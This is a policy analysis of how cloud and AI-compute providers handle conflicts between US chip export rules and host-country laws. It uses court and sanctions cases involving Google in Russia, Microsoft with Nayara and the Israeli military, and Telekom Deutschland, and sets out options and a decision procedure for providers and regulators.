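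In December 2021 a Russian appeal court capped the penalty at 1 billion roubles for the first nine months, but set no limit after that. Google restored the account the day after it learned of the ruling, but did not let Tsargrad earn advertising money from it, presumably because paying a sanctioned man's company is harder to defend under US law than hosting its videos.

The compromise failed. In March 2022 a bailiff seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which held about 4.6 billion roubles. Without telling Google, the bailiff appointed an expert, who took one day to conclude that Tsargrad's account was not fully restored because it had no advertising income. The next day the bailiff paid Tsargrad 1 billion roubles. Tsargrad said it would use the money to support Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

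The subsidiary sold advertising and marketing services. By Google's account, it had no contract with Tsargrad and no technical means of restoring the channel, but the Moscow court had made it jointly liable. The bailiff also used the subsidiary's money to pay a separate fine of 7.2 billion roubles, which another court had imposed on the American parent for refusing to remove videos. That court had set the fine at 5% of the combined Russian revenue of the parent and its affiliates, of which the parent's own share was only 40 million roubles. A Chinese regulator could try to calculate a fine the same way under China's privacy law.

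Other Russian broadcasters, most of them linked to the state, filed more than 20 similar claims, and the Moscow court granted all but two. Google's subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in June 2022. In total, the Russian authorities seized more than £50 million of its assets. In September 2023, when Google had much less left to lose in Russia, it closed Tsargrad's channel again, this time citing EU sanctions on Tsargrad's content.

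The broadcasters also tried to collect abroad. Reuters' *Google wins UK injunction over YouTube block on Russian broadcasters* (2025) reported an estimate by the subsidiary's liquidator that some of the penalties had reached about 20 trillion times the world's annual economic output by January 2025. Mr Justice Henshaw of the English High Court called the sums "extravagant, indeed other-worldly", according to WorldECR's *Google wins UK ban on Russian media's overseas enforcement drive* (2025). He considered comity but permanently barred the broadcasters from enforcing the judgments outside Russia, because they had sued in breach of their contracts. An American court issued a similar worldwide injunction that year.

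In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also ruled for Google, finding that Russia had violated the company's freedom of expression and carried out the enforcement in bad faith. A lawyer at OVD-Info (2025), a Russian human rights group, expected Russia to ignore the ruling. The English and American injunctions help protect Google's property outside Russia, but they do not recover what Russia has already taken.

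### Microsoft suspends an Indian refiner

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, is one of its main owners. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned the company as part of its measures against Russia.

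Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within ten days. PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes the refiner's complaint that it had lost access to "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" despite fully paid licences. Nayara moved its e-mail to Rediff, an Indian company, but could not reach old messages and files stored with Microsoft, according to Outlook Business.

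Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order to resume the service. Microsoft restored it on 30 July, 12 days after the EU's decision and just before the hearing, so no judge had yet decided whether the suspension was lawful. Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in the company's favour, while Outlook Business reported that Nayara had withdrawn it and kept the right to file again. Both could be true, since a court can dispose of a case by letting the claimant withdraw it.

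The refinery also had to cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The direct damage from Microsoft's decision was that it disrupted Nayara's office work and cut off the company's access to its records.

Microsoft seems to have thought it was obeying EU law. Nayara blamed the company's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions. When Microsoft restored the service, it said it was talking to the EU about "service continuity" for Nayara, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. EU sanctions bind companies established in the EU, and other companies when they do business at least partly there. Microsoft is based in the US and Nayara used the software in India, but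 Microsoft has subsidiaries and data centers in Europe, so its lawyers could reasonably have worried that some part of the Indian service fell under EU law.

Microsoft's public statement did not explain what had changed. The EU may have reassured the company, or its lawyers may have decided the sanctions did not cover the service after all. Microsoft also has thousands of employees in India and a large business that depends on customers trusting it not to cut off their service without warning.

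A compute provider could easily make the same kind of mistake. Because it is unclear how BIS adds up chips under the November 2026 rule, a cautious provider might drop a customer that the rule doesn't cover. It would then have to defend that decision in the host state's courts without a clear American duty to cite.

### When a European company may drop an Iranian bank

The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, most of which concern Cuba and Iran. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption, as the Swedish law firm Vinge explains. In December 2021, the EU Court of Justice interpreted the statute for the first time in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland*.

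The United States reimposed sanctions on Iranian banks in November 2018. Less than two weeks later, Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, according to Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021). Telekom gave no reason. Its parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, which could penalise it for dealing with the bank. Courthouse News reported that Bank Melli could hardly function without telephone lines.

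The case reached a court in Hamburg, which asked the Court of Justice how the statute applied. The Court of Justice held that the ban on complying with US sanctions applies even without an order from an American official. A company can therefore violate the statute by dropping a customer because it fears US sanctions.

Proving the motive was harder, because German law generally lets a company end such a contract with notice and without giving reasons. The court's advocate general, who advises the judges, had proposed that a company should always have to justify ending a contract with a customer under sanctions. The judges instead ruled that a company need not give its reasons until the evidence suggests, at first sight, that it acted to comply with US law. The company must then prove that it had another reason.

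Telekom's timing was suspicious, and it had also dropped at least four other companies with links to Iran. A credible defence would have needed evidence such as unpaid bills or a pre-sanctions decision to leave the market.

If the company can't prove it had another reason, a national court can cancel the termination and require the company to keep serving the customer, unless this would cause the company disproportionate loss. The court must weigh the statute's purpose against the probability and size of the loss, and consider whether the company applied for an exemption, which Telekom had not done.

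The Court of Justice set no figure for disproportionate loss. Suppose a provider earns €1 million a year from a customer and has a 10% chance of losing €2 billion of American business if it keeps that customer. Its expected loss is €200 million, and a court might well let it drop the customer. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is €2 million, and the provider has a much weaker case.

According to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*, the Hamburg judges had doubted that an exemption would help much, because the Commission granted exemptions sparingly and a risk of economic loss was not enough to get one. The Court of Justice's ruling still gives companies a reason to apply, since failing to do so counts against them later.

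The statute's list of American laws does not include the chip controls, so a provider in Frankfurt can drop a Chinese customer because of the November 2026 rule without violating the statute. If a customer sued a provider in China under Decree 835, the provider would probably face a similar argument about motive, but it could not rely on the European court's test to excuse its conduct.

### Contract terms for the Israeli government

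A customer can also try to prevent a cut-off through its contract. Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. In an investigation republished by The Wire, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian used leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents to report that the contract bars both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. Israel reportedly wanted this protection because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza.

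The investigation also described a secret warning system. If a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company was to make a coded payment identifying the country. A similar promise to a large compute customer would undermine any confidential report the provider had to make to BIS.

Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. Google had long maintained that its terms of service applied to Nimbus, but The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cited an e-mail and other documents showing that Google's general terms did not cover the contract.

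No government has publicly ordered Google or Amazon to cut Israel off, so nobody knows whether the contract's restriction could be enforced against such an order. An American court would be unlikely to let a private contract override US law. Israel could still sue for damages in its own courts or refuse the companies new contracts.

### What Microsoft could see in Israel

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military was over Microsoft's own rules, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli Defence Ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025).

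On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a further review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

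The investigators examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, e-mails and messages, but never opened the customer's files.

| Question about the customer | Could Microsoft answer it from its own records? |
|---|---|
| How much Azure storage did it use in the Netherlands? | Yes |
| Did it use Microsoft's AI services? | Yes |
| Did the stored files contain recordings of civilians' calls? | No, unless it opened the files |
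| What did it do with Microsoft software on its own servers? | No |
| What did it do on other companies' clouds? | No |

Microsoft probably had the technical means to read at least some of the files, but it had promised customers not to do so in this kind of investigation. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The company already had the usage records when it did its first review, and the same kind of records became useful evidence once reporters had explained what the storage was for.

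The surveillance may have continued on another provider's cloud after the suspension. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report from June 2026, mentions press reports that the customer planned to transfer the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs contracts for national security work, and it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

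Microsoft faced some consequences within Israel, where its country chief left during the controversy, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported that Microsoft's restrictions were also complicating the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Microsoft probably did not intend this effect. The defendant had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors wanted to use against him.

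### What decided the outcomes

The location of a company's property and staff explains much of how it responded. Google disobeyed the first Moscow judgment for eight months while it appealed, then complied within a day when the penalty was about to start. It ended the service again after its Russian subsidiary went bankrupt. The change in EU sanctions gave it another reason to do so, so the timing alone doesn't prove that losing its assets made the decision easier. Telekom had property in both places, but it risked losing far more in the United States than a single bank's telephone contract was worth.

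Courts are also more likely to step in quickly when the customer depends on the service. Nayara needed its e-mail and files to run a refinery, and India needed the refinery. This gave Microsoft a strong reason to settle before the hearing. The Israeli unit could apparently take its data elsewhere, so the suspension disrupted its work less and achieved less. A compute rule would also achieve less if a Chinese customer could move to another provider with enough chips.

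How much the company knows about its customer affects when it acts and how well it can defend its decision. Google was slow to connect a broadcaster with its owner. Microsoft cleared the Israeli Defence Ministry in May but suspended some of the ministry's services in September, mostly because outsiders had supplied the missing facts. Reporters likewise learned of many of Megaspeed's contracts from leaked records that no single supplier is likely to have seen.

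These few disputes were unusually public and may mislead about how such conflicts normally end. A provider that quietly settles with a customer, or gets an exemption before anyone complains, leaves no court judgment. Russia's treatment of Google also took place during a war in which Western governments were supporting the other side.

### How renting AI chips differs

A provider can restore a suspended account quickly because the files are still there. But if it takes 1,000 H100s away from a customer, it will soon rent them to someone else. If a court later orders it to restore the service, it has to find another 1,000 chips or break its contract with the new customer. It would also need a BIS licence to give the chips to a Chinese-owned company.

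But a compute customer can often take its most valuable property, the model, when it leaves. Copying a 140-gigabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about two minutes. If the provider gives a day's notice, the developer can save its model and continue elsewhere. If the provider locks the account without warning, as Nayara says Microsoft did, the developer could lose months of work and would have a much larger claim for damages.

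The US compute rule also leaves more room for compromise than sanctions on a company, which often forbid nearly all business with it. Under the compute rule, a provider can keep a Chinese-owned customer by getting a licence or renting it less compute. But Google tried to give its customer most of the service, and the bailiff's expert still treated the missing part as disobedience. A Chinese court could likewise treat a smaller rental as disobedience if it made a training run impossible.

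Providers can also check more of the facts that the compute rule depends on, because they can count a customer's chips and check its ownership without reading its files. Microsoft would have had to read the Israeli unit's files to confirm what the unit was storing. A compute provider has the same problem when a rule depends on what the customer is using the chips for, as the exception for recommender systems does.

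Microsoft's employees in Beijing probably couldn't restore a Chinese customer's account in Singapore if headquarters had closed it. Google's Russian subsidiary was in a similar position. It couldn't restore Tsargrad's channel, but its bank account was the one the bailiff could reach.

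## Choosing a response: options for providers and for rule writers

Google lost money in Russia because its subsidiary there held cash that a bailiff could seize. A provider can decide in advance how much cash to keep in a host country, where to store its customer files and which employees can close an account. The government that writes the compute rule can sometimes get the same result by asking for something that host law allows.

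### The provider's six options

The table assumes an American provider and a host state that has a blocking law and limits what companies may give foreign authorities.

| Option | Main cost | Legal exposure that stays | How much of the compute rule still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the service to a local operator | Part of the revenue and most of the control | Little in the host state; questions at home about any control it keeps | Very little, unless the contract requires customer checks |
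| Keep advanced chips and services out | Customers who need them | The host's ordinary data and security law | Nearly all, for this provider's chips |
| Separate the host business in law and staffing | Duplicate staff and systems | Seizure of whatever the local subsidiary owns | All, for customers served from other countries |
| Seek a licence or an exemption | Delay and idle chips | A refusal, or a change of policy at renewal | All, if the home state sets the conditions |
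| Comply quietly | Little at first | A lawsuit over the real motive | Refusals work; reports to the home state don't get easier |
| Leave | The host market | Claims over broken contracts | All for this provider, but its customers may go elsewhere |

When a provider hands its service to a local operator, as with Azure in China, the home state loses control. The provider can limit that loss by negotiating terms before it delivers any servers, while the local company still needs something from it. For example, the contract could require the operator to trace the owners of any customer that rents more than 100 chips. A provider that hands over the service but can still disconnect customers is vulnerable to both states, because the home state can order it to disconnect them and the host state can punish it for doing so.

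Where a provider may lawfully install advanced chips, it can offer some instead of none and keep the whole site below the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so that no customer there can cross it. The provider must not link the site to its other data centers, which makes the site less useful to customers who want backups or spare capacity elsewhere.

Separation is mostly about who does the compliance work. *China's new regulations complicate compliance landscape for multinationals*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, suggests that companies consider moving this work out of China when it involves Chinese staff, data or suppliers. Staff in another country could sign any termination letter, and the Chinese subsidiary could regularly send its spare cash abroad, as far as Chinese currency rules allow.

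Officials can still treat the two companies as one. Hogan Lovells points out that subsidiaries in China must carry out China's countermeasures themselves, so a Beijing subsidiary might have to stop dealing with its parent company.

A provider that needs permission should usually ask the home state first. If BIS licenses the rental, the provider has no reason to drop the customer and violate the blocking law. Applying to the host state for an exemption is riskier because officials learn that the provider plans to obey the foreign rule. Waiting for either answer costs money. If 1,000 H100s reserved for a new customer stand idle for 60 days, at $2 an hour each, the provider loses about $2.9 million.

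Some providers will prefer to comply with American law without saying so. They can let a contract expire, or decline to add chips to it, and give no reason. This is safer than giving a false reason, which an internal e-mail could later disprove in court. But Telekom Deutschland gave Bank Melli no reason, and that didn't settle the matter. Under Decree 834, Chinese officials can also investigate a purely commercial decision. Quiet compliance also leaves BIS without evidence that the rule is working.

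Leaving the host state limits a provider's future losses, but the exit itself can cause a large loss. Hogan Lovells lists ending supply to Chinese customers among the acts that Decree 834 could cover. Customers have less to sue for if a provider lets its contracts run out over two years than if it closes in a week.

### What the rule writer can change

The government's options differ mainly in whether someone in the host country has to act against the host state's wishes.

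| Option | Host law it avoids | Evasion it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attach conditions before shipment | Blocking laws, because withholding a shipment requires no act in the host country | Breaking the conditions after delivery |
| Make future supply depend on past conduct | Blocking laws, for the same reason | Stockpiling chips or buying from other sellers |
| Place the duties on the headquarters | Limits on disclosure, if headquarters has its own records | Renting from a local operator whose records stay in the host country |
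| Accept totals or an auditor's certificate | Privacy law, and some objections to disclosure | Front companies and careless auditors |
| Let the provider declare a conflict | None directly, but it allows time for an approval | Delay |
| Negotiate with the host government | Any law that the host agrees to waive or apply differently | Weak local enforcement |
| Refuse to allow the chips there | All of them | Smuggling, renting abroad and domestic chips |

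Conditions before shipment work best when the chips arrive in batches, because an operator that breaks the conditions can lose the batches still to come. That threat weakens with every delivery. Suppose BIS licenses 2,000 chips in four batches of 500. Each chip earns the operator 50 cents an hour from permitted customers, and a banned customer would pay 25 cents more.

| Batches delivered | Extra yearly profit from cheating | Yearly profit lost if deliveries stop | Chance of being caught that would deter the operator |
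|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.1 million | $6.6 million | More than 17% |
| 2 | $2.2 million | $4.4 million | More than 50% |
| 3 | $3.3 million | $2.2 million | None is high enough |

The threat therefore fails before the last batch arrives. BIS could strengthen it by making access to spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips depend on the same record. BIS already puts similar pressure on foreign companies through the Entity List.

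Approving a whole company puts more at stake than approving one shipment. In 2024 BIS created an authorisation for data centers under its existing validated end-user programme (Export Compliance Daily 2024). Once BIS had vetted a company, American exporters could supply it without applying for a licence each time. The AI Diffusion Rule would have split this authorisation in two. One kind, called universal, was for companies headquartered in certain listed countries, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That would have let BIS deal with one head office about many sites, but BIS has formally rescinded the rule.

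The November 2026 rule keeps a simpler headquarters duty by making its exclusion for American companies depend on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This works where the American company owns the chips and runs the site, but it gives BIS much less information where a local operator signs the contracts.

If host law prevents a provider from naming customers, the home state could ask for aggregate figures instead. The total alone wouldn't be enough, because six Chinese-owned customers renting 10 million TPP each produce the same total as one customer renting 60 million, and only the single customer is clearly over the threshold. BIS would also need to know how much the largest customer rents and how many customers exceed the threshold. A provider in Shanghai would probably still need approval to send these figures,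 but Chinese officials might approve them more readily than a list of AI developers.

An independent auditor could go further by reading the customer files in the host country and certifying that nobody had exceeded the limit. But the certificate would be reliable only if the auditor was, and the PCAOB found serious faults in most of the audits it reviewed during its first full inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. BIS would also want to inspect a compute auditor's work, which would revive the dispute over access to papers. The governments might ease that problem by jointly choosing a firm from a third country.

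A procedure for declaring a conflict would help providers that are unsure how to respond. The provider would tell BIS which duty it can't perform, cite the foreign law and propose a substitute. BIS would have a fixed period to accept the substitute, grant a waiver or insist on the original duty. The CLOUD Act's 14-day procedure is a possible model. A declaration should suspend only the duty in dispute and leave the limit on chips in force. Otherwise a customer with 1,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^24 16-bit operations during a 60-day review.

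Without such a procedure, a provider may choose the broadest reading of an unclear order. IAPS describes a letter in which the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter did not clearly cover people who only used the models over the internet, but Anthropic cut off access to the models anyway.

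Refusing to allow chips into a country is the easiest policy to administer because it doesn't rely on anyone there. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports this policy for China. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called the November 2026 rule an important step and said that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The same policy would do much more collateral damage in Malaysia or Singapore, where many customers have no connection to China.

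### What Singapore and Malaysia have offered

The formal comment period is still open, but Singapore and Malaysia responded publicly within days. Neither has threatened to punish a provider for complying.

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the country would not condone companies using it to break other countries' laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). The two governments then agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

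Wong's offer matters because American inspectors would need Singapore's permission. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said the country could shape a standard for trusted AI data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Singapore has so far received praise and further talks, but it is still one of the five countries where chip shipments need a licence.

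Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani nevertheless said on 18 November that the country's operators should comply with the US rules. His government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once the US government had officially explained its requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

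The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that Malaysia was also asking how the rule applies to data centers that serve third parties. Companies wanted guidance too, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer instructions and more support with licences. BIS may find some of these questions hard to answer, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

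On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Washington can probably supply many of those names, because exporters have them and BIS now requires licences or reports for these shipments. In return, Malaysia could offer inspections. With such a deal, the two governments could find missing hardware more easily than hidden tenants, because an importer's name doesn't reveal who rents its chips.

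Malaysia's cooperation has a limit. The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States. But he rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

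Anwar was talking about chip production, so his remarks don't show what he would do if an American provider in Johor dropped a Chinese-owned tenant. But he said that the conditions foreign investors accept are a matter for private companies, which suggests that Malaysia wouldn't forbid the provider to comply with American rules. A Chinese company with Chinese chips could probably still build in Malaysia.

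### Where the dropped customers go

The main objection to strict duties is that a customer turned away by an American provider can rent from a company that Washington can't control, and BIS then also loses its records on that customer. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, suggested that the November 2026 rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom, which would be hard to justify if Chinese developers just went elsewhere.

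Chinese companies have used providers from other countries. In December 2025, Barron's reported that Tencent had gained access to 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. The American advocacy group ARI cited the deal in a letter urging the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act (ARI 2026). If the chips were B200s, they had a combined TPP of 540 million, which is 45 times the current threshold.

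The deal was lawful at the time, but such a provider would now need a BIS licence. To avoid the rule, the customer would have to find a provider that uses Chinese chips or has finished buying American ones. Such capacity may be scarce. The ARI letter quotes a Tencent cloud executive who called the shortage of chips and computing resources the company's most severe problem. The letter's signatories wanted a stricter law, but the executive had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage for their benefit.

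Whether the objection succeeds depends on how many of the lost chips customers can replace. Suppose Chinese-owned companies rent 100,000 chips from providers that BIS can control, and BIS stops all of those rentals. If the companies can find 30,000 chips elsewhere, the policy has reduced their supply by 70,000, but BIS can no longer monitor the 30,000 they still use. If they can find 90,000, the policy has reduced their supply by only 10,000, and BIS might have done better to license the rentals and keep the records.

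The answer may depend on the size of the job. A company that needs 800 chips to run a finished model can probably find another provider, but one that needs 20,000 in a single cluster has far fewer to choose from. BIS could therefore use its case-by-case review to license smaller rentals in return for good records and refuse the largest ones. It could also ask providers where departing customers went, although many won't know.

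### Whether leniency rewards obstruction

If BIS lets providers report totals where the host country forbids them to name customers, other governments have a reason to forbid it too. The US Supreme Court had a similar worry about the French blocking law. A provider could also choose a country with a secrecy law to avoid answering questions.

The home state can remove much of the host state's reward for secrecy by allowing fewer chips where it learns less. It might license 2,000 chips for a site if the provider names its customers, 500 if the provider supplies only totals and an auditor's certificate, and none if it supplies neither. The host state could keep its secrecy law, but its companies would get less computing power. Beijing might accept that, but it would at least have to choose between secrecy and chips, which a fine on Microsoft doesn't force it to do.

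Punishing a host government for tolerating evasion, as BIS has threatened to do, makes sense only if that government could have done more to stop it. Washington could give Johari the importers' names and see whether Malaysia investigates them. If Malaysia does nothing for six months, it will be harder for its government to blame missing records.

### A decision procedure

Providers and rule writers can work through the same steps but may reach different answers, because providers want to protect their money and rule writers want to keep control of the chips.

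1. Write down each act that the compute rule requires, and which company would have to perform it.
2. Find out who holds the licence, the customer contracts, the records and the ability to close an account.
3. Mark each duty as free, curable or a direct conflict under the law as it stands. Mark it again as if the host state had issued an order against the rule.
4. For every duty that could become a direct conflict, look for a way to make it unnecessary. The provider might keep the site below the threshold or serve large customers from another country.
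5. Get the remaining approvals before any chips ship, starting with the home state's.
6. Estimate what the provider would lose if the host state seized the site, and how much computing power would then be beyond the home state's control.
7. Decide whether to open in full, open a smaller site or stay out. Set a date to repeat the test, and repeat it earlier if the law, the operator or a large customer's owner changes.

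### A new data center with a local operator

Suppose a government invites an American provider to open a data center with 4,000 B200s. The country's law requires a local telecom company to hold the licence and sign the customers' contracts. The country also has a blocking law that lets its trade ministry forbid companies there from complying with a foreign measure it names, but the ministry hasn't used it against the November 2026 rule. Assume that BIS requires no licence just to ship chips to this country, that local law allows companies to send business records abroad, and that the provider has no business in China. The largest likely customer, whose parent company is in Shanghai, wants 500 chips.

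Those 500 chips total 18 million TPP, so the rental needs a BIS licence. The local operator would have to check the customer's owners and refuse service if BIS denied the licence. The provider could not do either itself, because it has no contract with the customer.

For now, the operator can carry out all five duties without breaking host-state law. If the ministry issued an order against complying with the American rule, the duties to refuse the customer or cut it off would directly conflict with that order. The duty to report might conflict too, because a report to BIS could count as complying with the rule.

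The provider can avoid most of this by starting with 300 chips, which total 10.8 million TPP. At that size, even a customer renting the whole site wouldn't need a licence under the November 2026 rule. The Shanghai-owned company could rent its 500 chips from the provider's own data center in another country, where the provider would sign the contract and apply for the licence.

A smaller site earns less but puts less hardware within the host state's reach. At 50 cents of profit an hour for each chip, the full data center would make about $17.5 million a year and the small one $1.3 million. If each chip costs $40,000, the full site puts another $148 million of hardware at risk. The extra $16.2 million a year is then worth the risk only if the yearly chance of losing the chips is below about 11%.

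The home state has more reason for caution than the provider, because a host government that seizes chips can keep running them for whoever it chooses. BIS therefore can't rely on the provider's calculation to protect the home state, but it could ask the provider to agree to the smaller site before the first shipment.

The provider could offer the government a second stage of 1,000 chips after a year. Before shipping them, it would want the trade ministry to confirm in writing that the operator may check who owns its customers and refuse anyone who lacks a required licence. It would also want an outside auditor to test the operator's checks. If the ministry refused to give that confirmation, the site would stay at 300 chips.

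If the ministry later banned compliance with the November 2026 rule, the small site could carry on as before, since none of its rentals would be large enough to need a licence. US sanctions on a named company apply to rentals of any size, so the operator could still face a conflict over a customer renting ten chips.
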